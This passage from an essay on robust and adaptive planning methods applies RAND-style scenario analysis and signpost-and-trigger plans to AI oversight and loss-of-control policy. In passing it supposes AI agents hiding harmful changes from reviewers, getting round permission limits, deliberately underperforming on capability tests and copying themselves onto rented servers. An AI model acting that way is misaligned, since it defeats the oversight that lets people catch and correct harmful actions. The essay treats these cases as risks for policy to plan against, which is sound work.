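The last cut removes every success from the box, but it also removes four failures. PRIM produces the whole series of boxes, and people choose the one that suits their purpose. Someone looking for weaknesses would probably choose the 12-future box, because it contains every failure. That box shows that the plan tends to fail when the agents make at least three times as many changes as people can review and at least 5 in 10,000 of those changes are harmful.

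Within the ranges tested, the reviewers' skill decides whether the plan succeeds only when there are 30,000 changes and 5 in 10,000 are harmful. In the other failures, so many harmful changes never reach a reviewer that the plan would fail even with better reviewers. A company that retrained its reviewers would therefore leave the main problem unsolved.

RAND's study of terrorism insurance similarly narrowed 17 assumptions to the two most important: how much Congress would pay uninsured owners, and the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, about twice those of September 11. Members of Congress could then focus their debate on these two and leave the rest to analysts.

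A plan often fails only when several conditions hold at once, as with the Inland Empire water plan. A failure region for a national AI policy might be the futures in which AI systems take on work faster than the number of qualified checkers grows, most operators have dismissed the staff who could run the service by hand, and faults spread faster than systems can be shut down. An official who tracked these conditions separately might find each one tolerable.

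### Revising the plan

If the company doubled the number of reviewers, its plan would fail in 9 futures instead of 10. Alternatively, it could narrow the agents' permissions so that only a fifth of their changes can do harm, and have reviewers check those first, then the rest if time remains. The plan would then fail in only 3 futures, those in which the agents make 100,000 changes and 20 in every 10,000 are harmful.

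Narrower permissions also reduce the useful work the agents do. Suppose the lost work costs $20 million a year and each harmful change that gets through costs $1 million. Each plan's regret in a given future is then how much more it costs than the cheaper of the two plans in that future.

| | Broad access | Narrow permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Futures in which the plan meets its goal | 17 | 24 |
| Futures in which it is the cheaper plan | 18 | 9 |
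| Largest regret | $140 million | about $20 million |

Broad access is cheaper in two-thirds of the futures because little goes wrong in them, but in the worst futures it costs $140 million more than narrow permissions. A planner who wants the option that is cheaper in the most futures would therefore choose broad access, while one who wants to minimize the largest regret would choose narrow permissions.

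RDM has no fixed rule for resolving this. Different measures of robustness can rank the same strategies differently, so the participants are supposed to choose one when they frame the decision. RAND's analysts often count the futures in which a strategy's regret stays below some tolerable limit. With a limit of $30 million, narrow permissions pass in all 27 futures and broad access passes in 24.

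Counts like these also depend on which futures the analysts put in the sample, so they aren't probabilities, and neither is the count of 120 bad cases in the Inland Empire study. For example, adding more futures with only 10,000 changes would improve the record of broad access without any new evidence about AI.

At the end, RDM analysts bring probabilities back in a less demanding form, by asking what someone would have to believe to prefer one plan to the other. In this case, narrow permissions save $140 million in the three worst futures and cost at most about $20 million extra in any other. If the three worst futures together have more than a one-in-eight chance, narrow permissions are cheaper on average, however the remaining probability is spread. A manager who puts that chance at 15 percent and one who puts it at 60 percent can therefore agree on narrow permissions. A manager who puts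 it at 2 percent would also have to look at the other futures before deciding.

The Inland Empire agency went through the same steps with a real plan. RAND first kept the plan's early investments but added a check every five years, with corrective action if the gap between projected supply and demand exceeded a set threshold. This cut the number of high-cost cases from nearly 120 to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded water recycling early and stored more surplus water for dry years, which reduced the number to 25. Adopting every proposed improvement would have removed almost all the high-cost cases but would have been harder to carry out. RAND had no good figures for what the improvements would cost, so it ranked the plans by difficulty and left the agency to decide how much difficulty to accept for the extra safety.

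### Proposals to use the method on AI

The fullest sketch of RDM for AI governance is *Rebooting AI Governance*, posted by a user called Utilon on 6 August 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI risk. It is part of a series on decision making under deep uncertainty. The post suggests simulating AI companies, regulators, the public and perhaps AI systems themselves as separate agents that react to one another. Its uncertainties include the speed of any sudden gain in capability, the number of secret AGI projects and the public's initial willingness to push back. Its policy levers include licences for AGI development, monitoring of the chip supply chain, and chips that occasionally save a copy of the model they are running for inspectors to check.

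Utilon would use the computer to propose policies as well as test them. Analysts would first find a handful of very bad scenarios. For each one, an evolutionary algorithm would try combinations of levers and keep those that no other combination beats on every measure at once. The analysts would then test these combinations in tens of thousands of other futures, since a policy designed for one disaster may do badly elsewhere. The measures stay separate throughout so that analysts can see trade-offs, such as a policy that reduces accidents by slowing useful research, which they would miss if they looked only at a single figure like the probability of catastrophe.

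The post calls its examples very rough and preliminary, and turning them into a model would be difficult. Its measures include "public trust in AI", for instance, but a modeller would still have to decide what raises or lowers that trust, and by how much. When a reader asked what conclusions such a study would reach, Utilon replied that it was hard to say before anyone had built the model, and that nobody had yet used these methods for AI governance. Utilon belonged to the Odyssean Institute, which planned to study global catastrophic risks in general by combining these methods with citizens' assemblies and expert surveys of emerging dangers.

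Three years later, Drescher (2026) made a similar proposal in *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance* and also knew of no one doing this work. According to Drescher, existing AI scenarios and models illustrate particular risks or support particular policies, but few include practical detail. For example, a think tank may know that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan would disrupt the supply of AI chips, but it is less likely to know which officials it would approach in the first two days or which of two prepared proposals it would bring them.

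Drescher suggests building a shared open-source model that think tanks could adapt, ideally with a consultancy's help. The method seems ready to use to her, and she worries more about whether think tanks have time for it. One of her reasons for thinking that preparedness needs attention is Mengesha's criticism that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect how everyone would coordinate if prevention failed. That criticism also bears on the choice of measures. The company in the example counts the harmful changes that get through, so its model wouldn't help decide who should do what in the hour after one does.

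Drescher acknowledges that the project could backfire. Think tanks that plan separately tend to make different mistakes, so one may be ready for a shock that surprises the rest. If they all adapt the same model, they may all overlook the same thing. An AI company could also run an open model to predict what its critics will do and reach the relevant officials first. Drescher thinks the benefits outweigh the danger of shared mistakes, which think tanks could reduce by coordinating openly. That seems right while hardly anyone plans this way, but it would be less convincing if one model dominated the field.

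### Testing a policy against a few written scenarios

A government without a modelling team can take a simpler approach by writing three to five contrasting scenarios and asking where a proposed policy would fail in each. Officials can do this in a workshop. The exercise treats no scenario as the main one, unlike the AI Futures Project's scenario scrutiny, which mostly varies one detailed story. Lempert and colleagues say such sets help organisations consider futures they would rather ignore. People also join a discussion more easily when it includes the future they already expect.

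The date AGI arrives is an obvious thing to vary. Sarma and colleagues' RAND report, drafted mostly by language models under human review, divides policies into those that make sense whenever AGI arrives and those whose value depends on the date. This is a useful first sort for a government that can't do everything. But a policy that makes sense whatever the date can still fail for other reasons. For example, limiting what AI systems can access makes sense in both 2028 and 2047, as long as the systems can't get round the limits.

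The weakness of a small set is that somebody has to choose it, and the choice can look arbitrary or biased. It can also hide what makes a policy fail. Suppose the company with the AI agents had written three scenarios:

- a calm one, with 10,000 changes, 1 in 10,000 harmful and reviewers who recognise 90 percent
- a middling one, with 30,000 changes, 5 in 10,000 harmful and 70 percent recognised
- an alarming one, with 100,000 changes, 20 in 10,000 harmful and 50 percent recognised

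The company's original plan passes in the calm and middling scenarios and fails badly in the alarming one. But the number of changes, the agents' errors and the reviewers' performance all get worse together, so the company can't tell which to blame. It also never looks at a future with 100,000 changes and a middling rate of harm, in which about 46 harmful changes get through, nearly four times the limit. Scenario writers tend to group bad conditions together because that makes a coherent story, while sampling also produces futures in which only some conditions are bad.

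Drescher argues that AI governance has too many interacting parts for a few scenarios to cover. Her example is a crisis over Taiwan, where the company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. China might block the island's exports, block the imports its factories need, or invade. The factories might be destroyed by their owner, defended, captured intact, or left idle because staff stay at home. That makes twelve combinations, even without considering what the American government has stockpiled or how the Netherlands, home of the main supplier of chipmaking machines, would respond. Some of these combinations make little sense, and many would call for the same response, so the number that matter is smaller than the full count. Drescher treats her claim as an assumption to test. Researchers could do so with fairly little effort by running a policy that has passed a scenario workshop through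 a model of the same problem and checking whether the model reveals a failure that the workshop missed and that officials find believable.

### Whether anyone can model AI control

RDM depends on a model, and the main objection to using it for AI is that no trustworthy model of AI control exists. Water engineers know how rain reaches an aquifer, even if they don't know how much rain will fall. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how capable AI systems escape human direction, or how institutions lose the ability to supervise them. Running a bad model ten thousand times doesn't improve it, and the volume of output may make it look more authoritative than it is.

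Existing models cover only parts of the problem. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model estimates when AI will automate coding and research. An RDM study could use those dates as inputs, but it would still need to connect them to what companies let their AI systems do and whether people could stop those systems. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project comes closer to what RDM needs. It mapped the main arguments about AI risk, and the plan was to turn the map into a model that would estimate the probability of a given catastrophe, or the chance that a given safety approach would prevent it. Users could replace the experts' estimates with their own, which would suit RDM well. But the planned model would produce probabilities, and an RDM study would need to show how particular policies perform and where they fail.

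*Rebooting AI Governance* warns against adapting DICE, a well-known model of climate economics, to AI because DICE assumes that markets are in balance and that people foresee the future perfectly. A model with those assumptions would leave out the surprise and panic that a sudden advance in AI could cause, which are a large part of what a government would need to plan for.

Defenders of RDM reply that its models need to be plausible but don't have to be accurate. Lempert and colleagues treat a model as a way to work out what follows from a set of assumptions. Analysts can run the model with each set of assumptions that experts propose, and if experts also disagree about how the system works, analysts can build rival models and check whether a policy works in each. RAND's climate model couldn't predict emissions to within a factor of ten, but it still helped analysts compare taxes with subsidies.

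The company's model can be used to test how far this reply holds. The model assumes that harmful changes are spread evenly across reviewed and unreviewed changes, but an AI agent that wanted to avoid detection might save its harmful changes for when nobody was looking. If every agent did this perfectly, the original plan would fail in 12 futures instead of 10. The plan with narrow permissions would still fail in only 3, because under it the reviewers see every change that could do harm in most futures. Narrow permissions therefore remain the better choice after the assumption is corrected.

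The model also assumes that the limits on permissions work. If the agents can get round them, narrow permissions are no better than broad access. The plan fails in 10 futures again, and the company has paid $20 million for nothing. Getting round the limits is one of the routes to loss of control that Apollo Research describes. Somebody had to think of this possibility, because it wasn't in the model and no amount of sampling from the original 27 futures would have revealed it.

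So the reply works against the complaint that a model's numbers are uncertain. It also works fairly well against the complaint that experts disagree about mechanisms, as long as someone has proposed the right one. It doesn't protect against a mechanism that nobody has imagined. Planning around a single scenario and relying on an expert's intuition have the same weakness, but a planner with thousands of simulated futures may be more tempted to believe that nothing has been left out.

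AI control also has much less data to test models against than the climate study had. RAND's analysts could discard any scenario whose modelled past didn't match fifty years of data. A modeller of AI control has only a few years of incidents and experiments, mostly involving systems weaker than those the policy is meant for. With so little evidence to rule scenarios out, the modeller has to consider a wide range of assumptions, and if the range is wide enough, almost any policy fails under some of them. The analysis may then produce only a list of possible failures that the participants already knew about.

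The objection is therefore strongest against a single model of whether humanity keeps control of AI, which is roughly what the most ambitious proposals would need, and much weaker against models of particular parts of the problem. Organisations can measure how many actions people can check, how long a shutdown takes, and how quickly staff lose the skill to run a service by hand. A model that combines these measurements doesn't need a theory of machine intentions. The company's formula was crude, but it showed that hiring more reviewers would barely help and that the value of narrow permissions depends on whether they can be bypassed. The company should next pay people to try to bypass them.

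## The case for adaptive plans with signposts and triggers

Narrower permissions would cost the company about $20 million a year in lost work from the first day, even if its agents turned out to need little supervision. An adaptive planner would look for a way to postpone that cost without risking the worst outcomes. The company could let its agents keep broad access while their workload is small, decide now when it would narrow their permissions, and prepare enough to switch quickly.

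An adaptive plan sets out what to do now, which signposts to watch, and what to do when one reaches its trigger. A signpost is an indicator that shows whether the plan's assumptions still hold, and a trigger is the value at which a prepared action begins. The official who expects human-level AI in 2028 and the one who expects it in 2047 could both sign such a plan, because they would only have to agree on what the government should do if the evidence began to favour one forecast. The approach depends on signs appearing early enough and on people acting on them, and both are in dispute for AI.

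### Finding the assumptions a plan rests on

Assumption-based planning, RAND's method for the US Army, starts with an existing plan. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) divides the method into five steps, and Dewar's later book of the same name illustrates them with a dinner for two on a restaurant patio.

1. **List the assumptions.** The guest is free on Friday, the patio has a table, the evening is dry and the car starts.
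2. **Pick out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.** The plan collapses without a load-bearing assumption, and a vulnerable one could plausibly fail in the time the plan covers. On a first date, the guest's availability is both. For a spouse's birthday, it is load-bearing but fairly safe.
3. **Choose signposts.** A forecast of rain that morning shows that the patio is in doubt.
4. **Take shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold.** The host books a table and has the unreliable car repaired.
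5. **Take hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.** The host asks a neighbour whether he could borrow a car if his own broke down.

Unwritten assumptions cause the most trouble. For example, a host may plan a meal without ever asking whether the guest eats fish. In late 2000, Dewar's team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans seemed to rely on the economic boom continuing. He was surprised, but agreed that it would be wise to consider a downturn. The market fell before the company had finished considering one.

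People also find it hard to imagine how a familiar assumption could fail. For the Army, RAND asked 16 experts to imagine waking after 30 years asleep and having to work out the Army's job. They could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. Their questions, such as whether the United States was still the world's policeman, showed which changes they thought plausible and important. An agency planning for AI could run the same exercise with a three-year sleep.

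Dewar and colleagues want signposts to be unambiguous and hard to fake. In their work for the Army, technological signposts could be faked but were fairly clear. The time from a weapon's first demonstration to its use in the field is roughly known, so a genuine demonstration gives a usable warning. Political signposts were hard to fake but much less clear. For example, if the United Nations, rather than the United States, intervened in three of the next four conflicts, that wouldn't prove it had taken over the role of policeman, and planners would have to judge how many such cases would be enough. Most signs of a gradual loss of control over AI would be similarly ambiguous, since one firm that can no longer do its work without AI proves little about a whole economy.

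A useful signpost may also lie outside the planner's own field. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field, and the investment made sense only if gas prices held up. European countries had an informal agreement to buy no more than 35 percent of their oil and gas from the Soviet Union. If relations with Moscow improved, they might drop the limit, and cheap Soviet gas would push prices down. Shell therefore had to watch diplomacy as well as the gas market.

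### One assumption about AI, worked through

Many AI policies rest on the assumption that evaluations will detect a dangerous capability before a company deploys the model. It is load-bearing wherever test results decide which safeguards apply, because if the tests miss the capability, nobody adds the safeguards. A first attempt at the remaining steps might look like this:

| How the assumption could fail | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
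|---|---|---|---|
| Testers don't find the best way to use the model | Users achieve things after release that testers could not | Give outside testers more time and access | Release in stages and keep the ability to withdraw the model |
| The model underperforms on purpose | Results change when a test looks more like ordinary use | Make tests harder to recognise | Add safeguards before the tests call for them |
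| Competition leaves too little time for testing | Days between the end of training and release | Agree on a minimum testing period | Strengthen likely targets, such as water companies, whatever the tests find |
| The harm happens inside the company, before deployment | Untested models receive wide access to internal systems | Test before internal use | Keep logs and a shutdown procedure for internal models |

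These signposts vary widely in quality. Anyone with access to the dates can count the days spent on testing, and a falling number gives a warning before anything has gone wrong. Discoveries by users come too late for the current model, but they are a warning about the tests for the next one. A model that underperforms on purpose is the hardest case, because it falsifies the signpost. Dewar and colleagues had the same worry about military opponents who send false messages. Where a signpost is weak, the plan has to rely more on hedging.

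The table doesn't show which hedges to adopt now, which can wait, or what to do if the first response isn't enough. Dutch researchers developed a way to plan the whole sequence.

### Mapping what comes next

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines a planning method descended from RAND's with a technique for mapping sequences of measures. The resulting method, DAPP, starts from the idea that every action eventually stops being adequate. Planners set a measurable objective and then look for each action's adaptation tipping point, the condition at which it no longer meets that objective. For a dike, this might be a certain rise in sea level.

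Planners then use scenarios to estimate when the condition will arrive. People who disagree about how fast the sea will rise can still agree on how much rise the dike can withstand. The estimate can be rough. Haasnoot and colleagues consider it enough to know that a tipping point will come in about 50 years, at the earliest in 40 and at the latest in 60.

The result looks like a metro map. Each line is an action and ends at that action's tipping point, and transfer stations show which other actions are available from there. In the paper's example, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Planners can then switch to action A or D, either of which would last the rest of the century. Action B would require another switch after about five years. Action C would last the century in every scenario but one. A scorecard next to the map compares the costs and side effects of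 each route. A government might accept the risk that C would fall short if A and D were too expensive.

Some actions rule out others. The IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake, stores fresh water for much of the country, and its surplus drains into the sea by gravity. As the sea rises, the government could let the lake rise with it and build higher dikes, or it could hold the lake at its present level and install very large pumps. Both options protect the surrounding land, but choosing the pumps rules out raising the lake to store more water for droughts. A planner who looked only at flooding would miss this. Haasnoot and colleagues estimated that the current policy would be enough for about 30 years, and improvements to it for another ten. They simplified the problem heavily and offered the case as an illustration and a tentative first test.

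A finished plan lists the actions to take immediately, the immediate steps that will keep later options open, what to monitor, and which triggers to use. When a trigger is reached, planners may defend the plan, correct it, take advantage of good news, or start planning again because the original assumptions have failed. Planning for good news matters for AI too, because a company might agree to tight limits more readily if it knew what record of safe operation would qualify its systems for wider access.

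A trigger has to come before the tipping point by at least the lead time, which is how long the response takes to carry out. If a dike takes ten years to raise, the trigger has to come at least ten years before the sea becomes too high for the existing dike.

### The Thames Estuary plan

London relies on a plan of this kind. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, closes against dangerous tides, and walls and embankments line the banks. Nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. Replacing the barrier too early would waste a great deal of money, but if the government acts too late, London may flood. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the Environment Agency and its partners published in 2012, covers the period to the end of the century and beyond. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary Asset Management (TEAM) 2100 programme* describes the plan as designed to adapt to different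 projections of sea-level rise.

The barrier could reach its tipping point while its gates are still high enough to hold back floods. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that as the sea rises, the gates will have to close more often for ordinary high tides. If they close too often, engineers can't maintain them properly and they become less reliable. Frequent closures also block ships and affect water quality upstream. Raising the walls upstream is a comparatively modest measure that prolongs the life of the very expensive barrier, because the agency can then let higher tides through. Later in the century, the main options include upgrading the present barrier and building a new one further downstream.

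The Environment Agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences, the barrier's operations, wildlife habitat, and the number of people and properties at risk. According to its *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), sea level helps it decide when to raise the defences and when to build something as large as a new barrier. The agency monitors the indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*.

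The ten-year monitoring review, published in 2021, found that sea-level rise had accelerated in recent decades. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100) monitoring reviews*, most defences were still in good condition but were deteriorating faster because of climate change, and the agency needed to better understand how to manage the barrier and its closures. Hatchwell (2021), writing for a local news site, reported that the sea had risen by 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990, up from 1.4 previously, and that the review projected a rise of 1.15 metres by 2100. At 3.6 millimetres a year, the sea would rise only about another 30 centimetres by then. Because the projection depends on a large further acceleration, the agency has to set its dates using climate models as well as tide gauges, so the plan still contains a forecast.

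The 2023 update moved the deadline for raising the upstream defences from 2065 to 2050. It also called for a decision by 2040 on how to protect London at the end of the century, so that the chosen scheme could be working by 2070. That allows 30 years for design, approval and construction. The Environment Agency has continued to monitor the estuary, and in August 2026 it added a summary of its 15-year review to *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023).

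The Thames case shows that an organisation can bring forward its own deadlines in response to measurements, without waiting for a disaster. The councils and owners responsible for many of the defences still have to plan and pay for the work, which will be harder. The Thames is also easier to plan for than AI, because the sea rises slowly, its level can be measured without risk of deception, and a review every ten years is frequent enough. If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would double 30 times between two such reviews.

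### A pathway map for AI oversight

The company with the AI agents can draw its own map. It still wants at most 12 harmful changes a year to get through, and its staff can still review 10,000 changes a year. Suppose the agents now make 10,000 changes a year and this number doubles every year. Suppose also that 5 in 10,000 changes are harmful, that reviewers recognise 70 percent of the harmful ones they see, and that any switch to a new arrangement takes six months.

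Broad access reaches its tipping point when harmful changes reach 12 a year. Under the earlier formula, that happens when 0.0005 × (*N* − 7,000) = 12, where *N* is the number of changes a year, so the tipping point is 31,000 changes a year. The company would get there in about 20 months. It has to start narrowing permissions six months before that, when the agents are making about 22,000 changes a year. Under narrow permissions only a fifth of the changes can do harm, so the limit is five times higher.

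| Current action | Tipping point | Signpost | Trigger | Action that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad access, with people reviewing what they can | 31,000 changes a year | Changes a year | 22,000 | Narrow the agents' permissions |
| Narrow permissions, with risky changes reviewed first | 155,000 changes a year | Changes a year | 110,000 | Add a separate AI system that checks every risky change |
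| AI checker, with people checking a sample | 12 harmful changes a year get past it | Harmful changes planted as a test | Tests suggest that about 8 a year get past | Cap the agents' work and have staff do the rest |
| Capped work | Staff can't do the rest in time | Drills without the agents | A drill overruns its time limit | Hire and train more staff |

The company also needs a trigger to cap the agents' work at once, whichever action is in force, if it confirms that an agent has got round its limits. It can't spend six months preparing for that, so it has to be ready from the start and keep enough people who know how to do the work. If it dismisses them when the AI checker arrives, it loses the option of a cap, much as the Dutch would lose the option of a higher lake if they installed pumps.

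The number of changes is a poor signpost on its own. If 20 in 10,000 changes were harmful instead of 5, broad access would fail at 13,000 changes, and the company should already have begun to switch. It could notice this because its reviewers would catch about 14 harmful changes a year instead of three or four. The first trigger also depends on how fast the workload grows. If the workload doubled every four months, the trigger would fall to about 11,000 changes, barely above the present level.

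AI policy already has some parts of such a map. Developers test their models against capability thresholds. The EU's AI Act provides for record-keeping, monitoring and incident reporting for high-risk systems. The high-risk duties now start in December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Mengesha finds far fewer mechanisms that connect one organisation's triggers to another's response, or that measure effects outside the companies. Triggers based on what people can still do, such as the number of actions they can check or the results of a drill, would help fill that gap.

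### Frontier safety frameworks as triggers

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy of if-then commitments, which tie specified model capabilities to required safeguards. The company names a dangerous capability, such as giving serious help with a cyberattack, and describes the level at which its existing safeguards would no longer be enough. It tests its models for signs of that level, and if a model reaches it, the company must have stronger safeguards in place before going ahead.

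In DAPP's terms, the test result is the signpost, the capability level is the trigger and the safeguards are the prepared action. Tests can also allow for lead time by giving warning before a model reaches that level, but only if the safeguards can be built in the time that remains.

Mengesha examined policies published between 2023 and 2025 and thinks they used triggers well. The triggers were Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's High and Critical levels, and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. The policies specified who would decide and what documents they would need, and committed the companies to withhold or halt deployment if the safeguards were missing.

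However, each policy deals mainly with one company's own models and treats each hazard separately. Mengesha lists situations for which the policies have no explicit trigger or response, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself, or a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety procedures. Gradual loss of control would mostly not set off these triggers either. If a customer dismissed everyone who could check a model's work, the model's capabilities would not change, so it would not cross a capability threshold.

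A trigger can also loosen a commitment. Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same threshold without them. Mengesha considers this the right kind of mechanism because it is open and conditional, but points out that it relaxes the commitment without limiting the damage. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company had later gone further, dropping its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A rival's progress has thus become a signpost for Anthropic, with continued development as the planned response.

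### A registry of planned responses

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to extend if-then planning beyond single companies. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel with rotating members. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file plans listing their triggers for action, the actions they would take and the resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps and overlaps. The scenarios could be public while the plans stayed confidential.

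Suppose the scenario is a model that has copied itself onto rented servers. The AI company plans to ask the cloud provider to shut the servers down within an hour. The cloud provider plans to wait for a court order before cutting off a paying customer. Each plan is reasonable on its own, but together they could leave the model running for days. If the authority has both plans on file, it can spot the conflict in advance, and the two companies can agree on what evidence would justify a temporary suspension.

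Other fields already have parts of this system. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. The nuclear industry has a standard scale for incidents, so nobody has to negotiate definitions during an emergency. Mengesha thinks a registry could start with a set of scenarios, willing participants, a body to review their plans and regular tabletop exercises. It could begin in one country or among a few companies, without a global agreement.

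Mengesha also warns that the library may leave out the crisis that happens, and that companies or officials may try to influence which scenarios it includes. Participants may also treat a filed plan as sufficient preparation, or file plans they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out. To discourage empty promises, Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation or access to government contracts, and making participants post a bond that they lose if their trigger is reached and they don't act.

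A bond works only if somebody else can tell that the trigger has been reached. A power cut is easy for others to detect, but a company may be the only one that knows about a capability found in its internal tests. Outside access to test results would therefore matter as much as the size of the bond. Exercises would help with the other weakness, since a cloud provider that can't suspend a server within an hour in a drill is unlikely to do so in a crisis.

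### Whether rules should name their triggers

Government rules on AI tend to promise adaptation in less detail than a plan with signposts and triggers would. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* examined four prominent frameworks and found that none specified what kind of information would lead to a change.

| Framework | How it can change |
|---|---|
| US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | The institute calls it a "living document" and promises regular reviews |
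| China's interim measures on generative AI (2023) | A later, broader law is likely to replace them |
| US executive order on AI (2023) | Agencies have discretion, and a president can amend or revoke it, as President Trump did in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | The EU can amend certain provisions and add standards and codes of practice |

The EU, for example, can add systems to its list of high-risk uses or remove them, but it is unclear what it would have to learn first. These frameworks let policymakers change course but lack the signposts and triggers that adaptive planning calls for. The revoked executive order also shows that policymakers who can change a rule can just as easily remove it, with no new evidence about AI.

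The paper doesn't present the missing detail as necessarily a defect. Rules that try to anticipate every contingency will miss some, and a regulator with discretion can respond to a danger that nobody listed. This argument is serious when experts disagree about how people would lose control of AI. But discretion also lets a regulator put off a decision indefinitely, because no observation obliges it to decide. A compromise would be to name a few signposts and a first response to each, while leaving the regulator free to act on anything else. The Thames plan similarly combines fixed indicators with a broader review.

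Named triggers also need updating. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends that governments be able to change both the value of a threshold and the measure behind it. For example, a law might apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The government can lower that amount if developers learn to build equally capable models with less, but the law will need a different measure if computing power stops being a good guide to danger.

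Planners must also decide how much evidence is enough to set off a trigger. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* argues that regulators should accept incomplete evidence where harm could spread quickly through connected systems. For example, they might tighten a safety standard after worrying interim results from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, without waiting for the final report. An early trigger gives regulators more time to respond but produces more false alarms, which Mengesha warns damage a warning system's credibility and create pressure to relax it. A later trigger avoids some false alarms but may leave too little time to act.

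## The case for acting before any warning, and whether warnings come in time

However early planners set a trigger, something has to happen before they act. Some people think the worst kind of loss of control will give no sign that anyone recognises in time. They want governments to restrict AI development now and relax the restrictions later if the danger proves smaller than they fear. An adaptive planner would hold off on restrictions now and impose them later if a trigger is met.

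People who want to act before any warning argue that a loss of control could be permanent, that nobody knows how far AI can advance before one becomes possible, and that the clearest sign might be the loss itself. The last claim is the easiest to check. Events in 2026 show how long measurements of AI stay useful and how long developers take to notice their systems' misbehavior.

### A treaty that would not wait for a trigger

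Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, they propose that governments forbid any work that brings superintelligence materially closer. They would stop far short of superintelligence because nobody knows when further progress would produce it.

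The draft bans training a model using more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ to a new international agency before starting, and could do smaller runs freely. Within 120 days, governments would also move every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to sites the agency can inspect.

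The limit on chips makes the limit on training harder to evade. Sixteen H100s can do at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so a cluster just small enough to escape inspection would need about two years at full speed to reach the banned amount of training computation. In about a week, it could finish a training run small enough to need no report. Yudkowsky and Soares call their numbers best guesses that need further study.

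The treaty also has signposts. The agency could order a pause if a reported run showed worrying capabilities, and its council could vote by a two-thirds majority to exempt work it considered safe, such as medical technology. But restrictions apply by default, and developers need evidence to loosen them.

Yudkowsky and Soares advise against smaller first steps that would only keep a later shutdown possible. They think the situation is already out of hand and doubt that it will become much clearer before it is too late. Researchers at the AI Futures Project take a milder view. According to Axios, they think people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

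There is no record of past cases to support a position like this. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) tries out a method for checking whether decision-makers understand the case for a decision, using the book's argument as a hard test. It finds that when uncertainty is this high, a case may have to rest on structural and theoretical arguments rather than the direct measurements that can support a case about a familiar system. A government that insisted on measurements before acting would therefore reject the treaty without considering the argument for it.

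### The missing fire alarm

The best-known argument against waiting comes from Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). It starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent responded. But in five of eight groups of three, nobody did, even when the smoke made them cough. If each student in a group had independently responded at the solitary rate, nobody would have responded in only one group in 64.

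Yudkowsky argues that each student tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting, and so saw only calm faces. A fire alarm solves this problem even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. Everyone who hears it knows that the others have heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky expects AI to produce many warning signs, but never a shared signal that lets people act without looking foolish.

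People can always explain an AI achievement away. Before 1997, some people thought a computer would need something like general intelligence to become world chess champion. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, they mostly concluded that chess was easier than they had thought. Experts are also poor judges of how close a breakthrough is, and people outside the leading project know even less. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one.

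A reader's comment on the essay puts the argument mathematically. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should expect to need 20 more rolls, however many they have already made, even just before the 1 comes up. If the last breakthroughs needed for AGI arrive like this, a planner who waits for the expected date to get close will still be waiting when AGI arrives.

Forecasts of AGI have given more warning than the die would. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date in the large survey of AI researchers moved 13 years earlier between surveys, and that forecasts from prediction markets and models based on computing power have also moved earlier. Yudkowsky also thought that people would be embarrassed to call AGI imminent until it was very near. By early 2026 some heads of AI companies were openly calling it imminent, so either AGI is very near or he overestimated how embarrassed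 people would be. He was right that experts would keep disagreeing.

Another reader pointed out that people respond to fire alarms partly because schools drill them to. A government could likewise choose a sign in advance, even a somewhat arbitrary one, and practise responding to it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends something close to this for the US government, with formal plans, triggers that set them off, and regular drills. Yudkowsky himself says an alarm works because people agree on what it means, even when the evidence behind it is weak. His argument is therefore strong against waiting for events to produce a consensus but weaker against a trigger agreed in advance, though that trigger would still have to come early enough.

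### Small disasters as warnings

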